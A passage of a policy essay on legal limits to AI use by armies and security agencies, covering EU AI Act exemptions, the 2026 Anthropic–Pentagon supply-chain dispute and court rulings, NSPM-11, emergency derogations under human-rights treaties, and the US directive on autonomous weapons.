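The definitions overlap most on terrorism. The Act lets police use live facial recognition to prevent a terrorist attack if the threat is "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable", which is close to the Court's own test for a threat to national security. Police who face such a threat could follow the Act, which requires prior approval and a report to a regulator, or call the operation national security and do neither. The Commission says the Act applies whenever police use AI to prevent or investigate crime. That covers nearly every terrorist plot, but leaves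 open what happens when an operation aims both to fight crime and to protect national security.

ECNL observes that developers will not distinguish between a system for investigating drug gangs and one for investigating bomb threats. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company selling a system cannot know whether a future threat will be general or imminent. She concludes that few companies will find it profitable to build systems for national security alone, in which case most products would comply with the Act anyway. This is plausible for facial recognition, which has a large police market, but less so for spyware. ECNL cites Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group supplied nominally for national security and which governments allegedly also used in ordinary policing.

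Journalists quoted by Statewatch fear that police could put climate protests under AI surveillance by citing national security. Under the EU Court's definition, an ordinary demonstration would not count as a national-security matter, because even a serious disturbance falls under public security. The Council of Europe convention leaves more of that decision to the government. A judge in the EU can apply the Court's definition only after somebody learns of the surveillance and brings a case. The result could also vary between countries, because Groussot and Petursson describe a continuing battle between national courts and the EU Court over who controls these concepts.

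Police and border agencies also benefit from gaps that do not mention national security:

- The ban on live facial recognition covers law enforcement, so border control falls outside it.
- The ban on predicting crime from a person's profile does not extend to predictions about migrants.
- The EU's large databases have until the end of 2030, including the systems that will use algorithms to judge whether travellers pose a security or migration risk.
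- Foreign authorities and international organisations are exempt when they cooperate with European police under agreements with adequate safeguards. Statewatch gives the example of Interpol, which is building an analysis platform that European forces could use.

Some of these gaps reflect lobbying. Statewatch obtained a document in which the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, claimed to have "triggered important changes" in the member states' position on the Act. Narrowing Article 2(3) alone would leave all four gaps in place.

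### Defence projects with civilian uses

The European Defence Fund finances some joint military research projects whose results could reach civilian customers. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, describes two. FaRADAI, which received €18 million and includes the German sensor maker HENSOLDT, develops AI that can adapt when a military unit has little data. The Spanish company Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN, which received €13.5 million and automates the response to cyberattacks on military networks. Indra also sells IndraMind, a system for both defence and civilian infrastructure. HENSOLDT makes computers that connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, but says nobody has used them for civilian purposes.

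EU money does not bring a project under the Act, since the exemption in Article 2(3) depends only on purpose. The Act also excludes research and development before a product reaches the market, whatever its purpose. It starts to apply when a company offers the result to a civilian customer, or when someone who already has it uses it for a civilian task. No EU institution monitors the systems until then. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that". Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify explained that member states' sovereignty over defence rules out American-style central oversight.

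People disagree about whether a check at that moment comes too late. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights network EDRi argues that it does, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data, trained the model or built in their assumptions. A military system may have learned from classified data, or from data about people who never consented. Ajanovic also thinks that systems designed to treat people as potential threats still do so in civilian use. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that military systems change constantly, so a single check would soon be out of date.

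Gambula disputes that military AI develops without rules. Armies impose procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory", and the Act applies as soon as anyone uses a system for civilian purposes, "even briefly". On this view, the exclusion only postpones the Act's checks until a civilian is exposed to the system. A rule that covered military development from the start would also burden many projects that are never used outside the armed forces.

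Each side is right about a different kind of check. When a facial recognition system is transferred, a regulator can measure how often it makes mistakes and whether it makes more with some groups of people. The regulator can repeat the test after each update, which answers Slijper's objection if someone pays for the testing. But it cannot find out where the training data came from if nobody kept a record, and military certification helps only if it covered the Act's requirements. An army could keep such records and release them only with the system, and the Pentagon's record-keeping rule for AI-assisted software suggests that a military buyer could manage this. The Act requires nothing similar before the transfer, and a borrower that cannot get the records has to retrain the system, replace it or do without.

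## When the supplier's own terms limit military use

Armed forces that are exempt from an AI law still buy much of their software from companies, whose usage policies list what customers agree not to do with a model. An exemption such as Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act removes duties the law would impose but leaves these agreements in place, so a supplier's terms can still limit what an exempt army delegates to AI.

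A contract term is a weak limit, because the supplier has to find out about a breach before it can object. A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which builds the restriction into the software. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, it can monitor how the customer uses it and cut off access. The central questions in an American dispute in 2026 were which of these powers the supplier had and whether a government may treat a company that limits military use as a security risk.

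### From a usage policy to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in 2024. The next year the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) records that the usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials showed no concern about these terms at the time. They gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

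That autumn the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

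On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that current AI was not safe and reliable enough for some uses.

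The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formalised the designation under two separate statutes. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had written the memorandum describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and told him the two sides were "very close".

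### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one against each designation. Lin heard the California case, which concerned Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. That section covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it "or otherwise subvert" it. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August.

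Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts, not a company's open argument over contract terms. Nothing in the record suggested that Anthropic could have sabotaged Claude once it was in use. The company could not access, change or shut down the model on Pentagon systems, and the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new version before fielding it. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all dealings with Anthropic. Lin also found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She emphasised that the Pentagon was free to buy AI elsewhere.

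The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) and concerned Section 4713 of Title 41. This 2018 law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military AI supplies during a war.

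On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions made no difference because the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason. The majority also accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that the phrase covers only subversive or deceptive acts.

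The courts could reach different results on the label because of the statutes, but the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Both noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to do business with Anthropic. Lin found that this undermined the claim that officials feared sabotage. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the contract dispute, not the company's public advocacy, had caused the exclusion, because the Pentagon had remained interested after years of that advocacy.

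On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but a dissent on the meaning of the statute makes his forecast more plausible.

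Until then, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider boycott. The label has already affected civilian business. Before Lin suspended the measures, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The National Law Review notes that contractors cannot easily tell whether the ban covers an accounting or personnel tool that runs on Claude, so a dispute about two military uses may lead some to drop Claude altogether.

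### What other developers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had "never raised" such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Lin's order describes the memo without deciding whether he was right, and a competitor's description is weak evidence of a contract's terms. Hegseth's January instruction is better evidence of what the Pentagon asks for, because it requires the "any lawful use" clause in all AI contracts.

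Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it against the Pentagon, according to the court's docket. They signed in a personal capacity. Trade associations including TechNet filed another. Neither brief shows what the employees' companies or the associations' members had agreed to sell. The associations had a commercial reason to object, because their members could face the same label over their own terms.

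### The vendor rules in NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were under way, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), a directive on military and intelligence uses of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that many people saw one of its provisions as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.

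Officials can end a contract for default, which means the supplier is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?*, a law firm's analysis, says that the provision also covers subcontractors. Officials can waive it for at most one year, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that they must tell the president's science and national security advisers when they do.

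NSPM-11 also requires departments to ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This rule would have changed little about Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not alter once the Pentagon had it. It matters more for models that run on a supplier's computers, where an update or a payment dispute could interrupt a military operation.

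These provisions leave a supplier's three ways of limiting use in different positions.

| Way of limiting use | What Anthropic could do | How American rules treat it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Prohibit two uses, without being able to see or stop a breach | The Pentagon must ask for "any lawful use", and repeated conflict with policy can end a contract |
| Trained refusal | Teach the model not to do certain tasks, subject to the Pentagon's tests | The D.C. Circuit treats it as manipulation under Section 4713, unless the full court changes that |
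| Remote change or shutdown | Nothing, once the model was on Pentagon systems | NSPM-11 requires prior approval |

This scheme is hard to apply to contract negotiations. A company that refuses a clause before signing has not disabled anything, and one refusal is hardly a repeated pattern. But a company that refuses the same clause in several contract negotiations might meet the description, and the memorandum leaves that judgment to the agencies that wanted the clause.

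### Should a supplier have a say?

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government that misuses its army but not a company's executives. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses after taking the contract. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. If that is accurate, a commander facing an attack might have had to wait for a private firm's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

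Suppliers may also set terms that supporters of human control would dislike. The power that lets one company refuse to support autonomous weapons would let another refuse to help defend an ally. Suppliers can change their terms too, as Anthropic did when it gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations.

One argument for the supplier's limits is that a promise of lawful use may not keep the choice of targets with people, because the law of armed conflict does not expressly reserve that choice for them. Military policy may require human judgment, but the department that wrote the policy can change it, and NSPM-11 orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum also prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against Americans, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. That does not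 answer Amodei's objection, which was about surveillance that current law might allow. Where a military or national-security exemption applies, a company's refusal may be the only rule that addresses the use.

Anthropic's two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, do not deserve equal respect. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that Claude would make mistakes, which is a technical limit like the maximum load an aircraft maker might specify. The Pentagon can test that claim, and a better model might make it obsolete. A more accurate model would not remove the objection to mass surveillance, and could make it stronger. How far a state may watch its own residents is a political question. A legislature is a better place to settle it than a contract negotiation, but legislators who have not settled it have little reason to complain when a supplier raises it.

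A supplier's refusal is an unreliable check on military delegation. A soldier can refuse an order on the spot, but a supplier usually has to refuse before the sale and, like Anthropic, may not know afterwards what the customer is doing. If a competitor offers a comparable model without the restriction, the army can switch, losing some time and money, and still delegate the decision. Refusal works better when few companies can supply a suitable model, but that is also when a government has most reason to resent it.

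### What a statute would have to say

A legislature that wants to protect these terms has to protect the supplier's refusal directly, because free-speech law may not be enough. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that punishing a company for declining to take part in something is not automatically punishment for speech. The article also found evidence of hostility to Anthropic's views in officials' own statements, but a future government may be more careful about what it says publicly. The D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that a speech claim can fail once a court accepts the contract as the reason for the government's action.

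A protective clause could read: "An authority may decline or end a contract because a supplier openly refuses a listed use. It may not, for that reason, treat the supplier as a security risk, exclude it from unrelated work or restrict other firms from dealing with it." The listed uses might include bulk surveillance of residents and choosing human targets without a person's decision. Without a list, a supplier could claim protection for any restriction it liked.

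Congress should also amend the definition of a supply-chain risk. It could replace "otherwise manipulate" in Section 4713 with "otherwise subvert", the phrase in Section 3252, or add that the section covers only hostile or deceptive acts. It should then say that a refusal trained into a model is not deceptive if the supplier disclosed it before delivery. The army would also need protection, such as requiring the supplier to keep the system running for six months while the army finds a replacement. Anthropic offered to help with such a transition, which suggests that a company could accept such a requirement.

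A legislature that decides suppliers should not restrict military use could instead require "any lawful use" by statute, which would at least put the choice to a vote. Legislators would have to specify whether the statute forbids only contract terms or also trained refusals, since a model that declines to answer when it has too little data may be working properly. The statute should also exempt security updates and ordinary commercial measures. The National Law Review warns that, under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the government could designate a software company simply because the company can cut off customers who do not pay. The penalty for refusing the required terms should normally be loss of the contract.

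Such a law would remove a check without replacing it unless it also specified which decisions people must make. Statutory limits on the two disputed uses would bind every supplier and every later defense secretary, and commanders would not have to ask a company for permission. The legislature would also have to decide how those limits apply in wartime.

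## Limiting emergency and wartime suspension

A civilian rule with a carefully drawn military exemption can still fail in a war, because a government may suspend the rule for everyone. A suspension can do more damage than the exemption, since it also frees hospitals, police forces and ministries from a rule that would otherwise still bind them.

Governments can suspend limits on AI delegation in three main ways. They can derogate from a treaty, under conditions the treaty sets. They can invoke a security exception, a clause that permits otherwise forbidden measures for security reasons, often without any declaration. Or they can use emergency powers in their own law, which may let a president or minister set aside ordinary statutes.

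### Derogating from a human rights treaty

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to derogate from some obligations "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) lists three conditions: such an emergency must exist, the measures must go no further than the emergency strictly requires, and they must not conflict with the state's other duties under international law. The state must also tell the Council of Europe's Secretary General what it has done and why, and report when the measures end. It can never suspend the bans on torture, slavery and punishment without law, and it cannot suspend the right to life except for deaths from lawful acts of war.

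Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, is stricter in some respects. The government must officially proclaim the emergency, and its measures must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. The article also protects more rights from suspension, including freedom of thought and recognition as a person before the law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, expects states to give notice immediately and again whenever they extend the emergency. Its *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) adds that ordinary restrictions on movement and assembly are generally enough to deal with natural disasters or violent demonstrations.

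Neither treaty protects a right to have a person make a decision. The UN committee comes closest when it says that "only a court of law" may convict someone of a crime, even in an emergency. That rule would be hard to reconcile with a verdict by software, but it would not stop a government from letting software choose whom to detain, as long as a court could review the detention.

The European Court usually accepts a government's claim that an emergency exists, because it considers national authorities closer to events. But the former European Commission of Human Rights rejected the claim of the Greek colonels who seized power in 1967, and the Court rejected Armenia's claim about demonstrations after an election.

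The Court examines individual measures more closely. After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey introduced a simplified procedure for dismissing public employees. The Court accepted that the emergency could justify the procedure, but found that Turkish judges had not properly examined one dismissed man's arguments. The derogation did not excuse this failure. A government that used software to draw up lists of people to dismiss would probably face the same test. In several other Turkish cases, the derogation gave the government no defence because the emergency had not changed the detention rule at issue.

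These safeguards have a large gap for armies. No state has ever derogated for a military mission abroad. In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom*, the Court interpreted the convention in line with the law of armed conflict, which let Britain intern prisoners in Iraq without a derogation. An army that uses AI abroad may therefore never have to give the notice that Article 15 requires.

A derogation from other human-rights duties also weakens the Council of Europe's AI convention, which has no derogation clause of its own. The conditions in its national-security clause, Article 3(2), depend on those duties, so they require less of a state that has lawfully suspended some of them.

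### Ukraine's derogations

Ukraine notified a derogation on 5 June 2015, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Derogation in time of emergency*. After Russia's full-scale invasion, it declared martial law for 30 days, as it told the Council of Europe (2022). Parliament has kept extending martial law, in recent years by 90 days at a time. On 26 October 2026, 293 deputies voted to extend it to 29 January 2027. UNN's *Parliament supported the extension of martial law in Ukraine* (2026) quotes a deputy who counted this as the current parliament's twenty-first vote on the matter.

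The short periods have not ended the emergency, and could hardly do so while the war continues. Gândul's *Ucraina prelungeşte legea marţială şi mobilizarea generală până în ianuarie 2027* (2026) reports that President Zelensky said in December 2025 that martial law would end only when Ukraine had security guarantees.

But Ukraine has reduced what it suspends. In April 2024 it restored five provisions, including those on freedom of religion, discrimination and the right to an effective remedy, according to the Council of Europe's *Note of Information* (2024). The list of suspended provisions was public, so outside lawyers could point out mistakes in it. Babel's *Zelenskyy limited rights in the Constitution and informed the Council of Europe* (2024) suggests that a legal analysis published on the Council's website in November 2022 may have prompted the change. It also reports that the clause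 on forced labour had been listed by mistake.

The narrowing only partly lasted. *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Ukraine's January 2025 notice covered liberty, fair trial, private life and, again, the right to an effective remedy. Private life and the right to a remedy matter most for AI. A government that wanted software to search everyone's phone records would need to suspend the protection of private life, and people the software wrongly picked out would need the remedy.

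The database also shows that a state can give notice quickly even while under attack. Between February 2024 and May 2026, Ukraine reported every extension within eight days of its start, and reported two of them before they began. Moldova, by contrast, ended its emergency on 30 December 2023 but did not tell the Council of Europe until 11 April 2024.

Prompt notices can still leave out important information. The notice Ukraine sent to the United Nations in February 2026 (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2026) enclosed a single page that cites the decree and the law but names none of the suspended rights. Readers had to find an earlier notice to learn which rights were suspended.

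Critics think Article 15 allows emergencies to last too long. *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* argues that states misuse it for entrenched problems, and the Court has never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary. But stricter conditions could make lawful derogation so burdensome that more governments skip it. The International Law Association found that states sometimes take emergency measures without declaring an emergency or notifying anyone.

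### Security exceptions and the trade ruling

The best-known security exception is in the World Trade Organization's (WTO) General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under Article XXI(b), reproduced in IELP Blog's *The Russia* (2019), nothing in the GATT prevents a state from taking action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including a time of war "or other emergency in international relations". The state does not have to declare anything or set an end date. Article XXI(a) also lets it withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests.

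For decades no WTO panel had ruled on whether anyone could review a state's claim to the national-security exception. Then Ukraine complained about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia. From January 2016, lorries and trains carrying Ukrainian exports to Kazakhstan had to enter Russia from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards. From July, Russia banned some of these goods from transit. In the case, Russia did not specifically answer most of Ukraine's evidence. According to the WTO (2019), Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction and should simply record that Russia had invoked the exception.

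The panel rejected this argument, though Russia won the case. HSF Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019) explains that, under the panel's reading of the clause, a state decides for itself whether a measure is necessary. But at least some objective scrutiny applies to whether the measure serves an essential security interest and whether a war or emergency exists.

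The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014, and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. It reasoned that the further a situation is from armed conflict, the more fully a state has to explain its security interests. But it declined to assign responsibility for the crisis, so Russia could rely on an emergency that its own actions in Ukraine had helped to create.

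Much depends on where a drafter puts the words "it considers." The panel read them as letting the state make the final decision on necessity, but not on whether there was an emergency. Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's AI convention does not contain them, so a reviewer could examine whether an activity really relates to national security, but the convention has no court to do this.

Even a right of review may achieve little against a powerful state. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled that the national-security exception did not cover American tariffs on steel and aluminium, because there was no war or comparable emergency. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions. It appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings have had no legal effect.

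### Emergency powers in national law

Domestic emergencies in the United States have lasted for decades. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the country had been in a declared national emergency since 1933, which gave the president extra powers under about 470 provisions of law. President Truman's emergency for the Korean War was still in force twenty years after the fighting stopped.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president must now name the statutes he intends to use, and an emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Renewal has become routine. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, and every president since has continued it. By November 2025 it had lasted 46 years. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute that tracks emergencies, counted more than forty in force in 2025.

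Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. President Trump vetoed two resolutions against his border emergency in 2019. In 2023 Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency about a month before President Biden had planned to end it himself.

The number of emergencies makes the problem look worse than it is. Most exist because the law on economic sanctions requires a declared emergency, and they do not relax safety or labour rules. Still, an annual deadline does little when the official who uses the powers can renew them alone. In Ukraine, parliament at least has to vote on each renewal.

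The suspension of a rule can also outlast the war that justified it. American immigration law banned employers from bringing in foreign workers under contract, partly to protect wages at home. In August 1942 the government suspended the ban for Mexican farm workers to relieve wartime labour shortages, in what became known as the Bracero Program. The war ended in 1945, but farmers had come to depend on the workers. Congress gave the programme a new legal basis in 1951, during the Korean War, and let it expire only at the end of 1964. Employers had signed more than four million contracts by then.

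Congress renewed the programme openly, and it lasted because the people who benefited from the exception organised to keep it. AI delegation could make such exceptions even harder to end. If a ministry hands benefit claims to software during a war and dismisses the staff who used to assess them, it would have to recruit and train new staff after the legal suspension ended before it could comply with the old rule.

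### The EU's emergency clause for AI

Article 46 of the EU's AI Act is an emergency clause for civilian systems. It lets a national regulator allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The assessment is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, normally required before anyone sells or uses it. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does this check itself.

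The clause postpones the assessment but leaves the underlying duties in place. The regulator may authorise the system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. It is less clear how the regulator can conclude this before the assessment is finished. The regulator must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object, but it need not share the police's sensitive operational data. The authorisation is for "a limited period", but the clause sets no maximum.

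In an urgent case, Article 46 of the Act lets police and civil protection authorities start using a system without authorisation, provided that they request it "without undue delay". If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. This may come too late to protect someone police have already arrested because of the output. For live facial recognition in public places, the Act requires police to request approval within 24 hours. A drafter could reasonably put the same deadline in Article 46.

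Article 46 has little to suspend until the duties for the listed high-risk uses take effect in December 2027. The EU postponed those duties through ordinary legislation, so no government had to declare an emergency, justify the delay as strictly necessary, or report it.

### What the defence-readiness proposals would change

The EU's defence-readiness proposals also use ordinary legislation. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a Defence Readiness Omnibus, a package intended to help Europe rearm by 2030. Authorities would have to decide on permits for defence projects within 60 days, and governments would have more freedom to exempt defence uses from EU rules on chemicals. In November the Commission proposed a regulation on military transport, including an emergency regime that would give armed forces priority on roads and railways and relax some ordinary transport rules.

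Parliament and the member states were still negotiating both packages at the start of 2026, so neither package had yet changed civilian law. Neither would amend the AI Act, but they could still affect delegation indirectly, because an office with 60 days to assess a munitions factory has a strong reason to use software to read the application.

The case for such changes is that an emergency clause would come too late, because a country cannot build ammunition plants after an attack has started and manufacturers need permanent rules before they invest. But the permit and chemicals rules would have no expiry date, so nobody would have to show later that the threat still justified them. A review after five years would address most of that concern without discouraging investors much.

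### A checklist for a suspension clause

A drafter who expects a government to suspend a limit on AI delegation can ask six questions about the suspension clause. The armed forces have a reasonable objection to each answer.

1. Who declares the suspension? The government should be able to start it, but it should lapse unless parliament approves it within about two weeks. The military's objection is that parliament may be unable to meet under attack, and that a debate could reveal plans. Ukraine's parliament has voted throughout the invasion, and it can approve a suspension without discussing operations.

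2. What triggers it? War or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation should be the test, and a reviewer should be able to check that it exists. Commanders will answer that they have to prepare before an attack, and that a cyberattack may give no warning. Under the European Court's case law a state need not wait for disaster to strike, so the clause can cover imminent threats. It should not cover general tension with a rival, which can last for decades.

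3. What notice must the government give? Within eight days it should publish which duties it has suspended, where and why. The armed forces would object that this shows an enemy where people have stopped checking the machines. The objection is strong for individual systems, which the government can disclose to inspectors with security clearance. It is weak for the list of suspended duties.

4. How long does it last? Ninety days is a reasonable period, with a new vote and a new justification for each extension. The military may say that an enemy could wait for the deadline, or that suppliers will not build a system that may become illegal in three months. Parliament can renew the suspension as often as the war requires, which answers the worry about the enemy. Suppliers do face a real cost, and the government may have to compensate them.

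5. Who reviews it? A court should decide whether the emergency exists and whether each measure relates to it, and allow commanders more room on what is necessary. The usual objection is that judges are slow, lack military knowledge and might leak secrets. Review after the event delays nothing. EU law already provides for closed hearings when a government challenges another's wartime departure from the rules of the EU's single market.

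6. Which duties can never lapse? The list might include a court's decision on every criminal conviction, a judge's review of detention, records of what the software decided, and enough trained people to take the work back. The military will object that nobody can review a decision to intercept a missile in the seconds available, and that keeping staff for work software already does wastes people in a war. Missile defence belongs in the permanent exemption, which can define that activity precisely. The cost of the staff is harder to dismiss, but a government can keep a small trained reserve, much as armies do with soldiers.

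## Military rules that limit the military itself

Where a law on AI exempts the armed forces, a defence ministry can still bind them with its own orders. Its reviewers hold security clearances, so they can examine a secret weapon, even before anyone builds it. But the ministry can also change those orders.

The most detailed public example is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department revised it in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to every part of the department and to every stage from design to combat.

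### What counts as autonomous

The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and a weapon still counts as one even if a person watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and steer the munition, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

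Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specific the operator's choice of target is. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a selected target, but a model of tank does not. If an operator sees a column on video and sends a drone after it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same drone to destroy any tank of a certain model within an area, it is autonomous, because the software decides which tanks to hit. The Ukrainian drones that steer themselves to a chosen target after jamming cuts the radio link would be semi-autonomous.

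The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, unguided munitions or any system that is not a weapon. Software that chooses and attacks a computer network on its own therefore needs no approval under these rules.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule is that a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper for UN talks that no single level suits every weapon and situation. A person can therefore exercise judgment well before the shot. A commander who decides where a drone searches, for how long and for what targets may satisfy the rule, even if nobody sees the target before the drone strikes.

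Other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for input. Its controls must show clearly which actions the system performs and how to switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can and cannot do.

Bloomberg notes that the directive stops far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive limits delegation mainly by specifying who must approve it.

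### Two reviews, four exceptions and a waiver

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

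Before development, the officials check the weapon's design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests have shown how the weapon performs against a realistic adversary, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that lawyers have completed their review. Someone must also be ready to monitor changes in how and where the forces use it.

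Formal development begins only after early design work, so laboratory research and first prototypes need no approval. Fielding means operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon bought the weapon, so a prototype needs approval if it is sent to a war but not if it is used in an exercise.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that protect a staffed base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle from sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment such as incoming missiles
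- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only by attacking equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers

The Pentagon's exemption is well drafted because it covers missile defence without covering everything else that needs a fast response. Its two exceptions for defensive weapons depend on the activity, the kind of target and the presence of a supervisor, and they exclude autonomous weapons that attack people. The department must record why a weapon belongs to an exempt group, and commanders need approval to use it in ways that fall outside that group.

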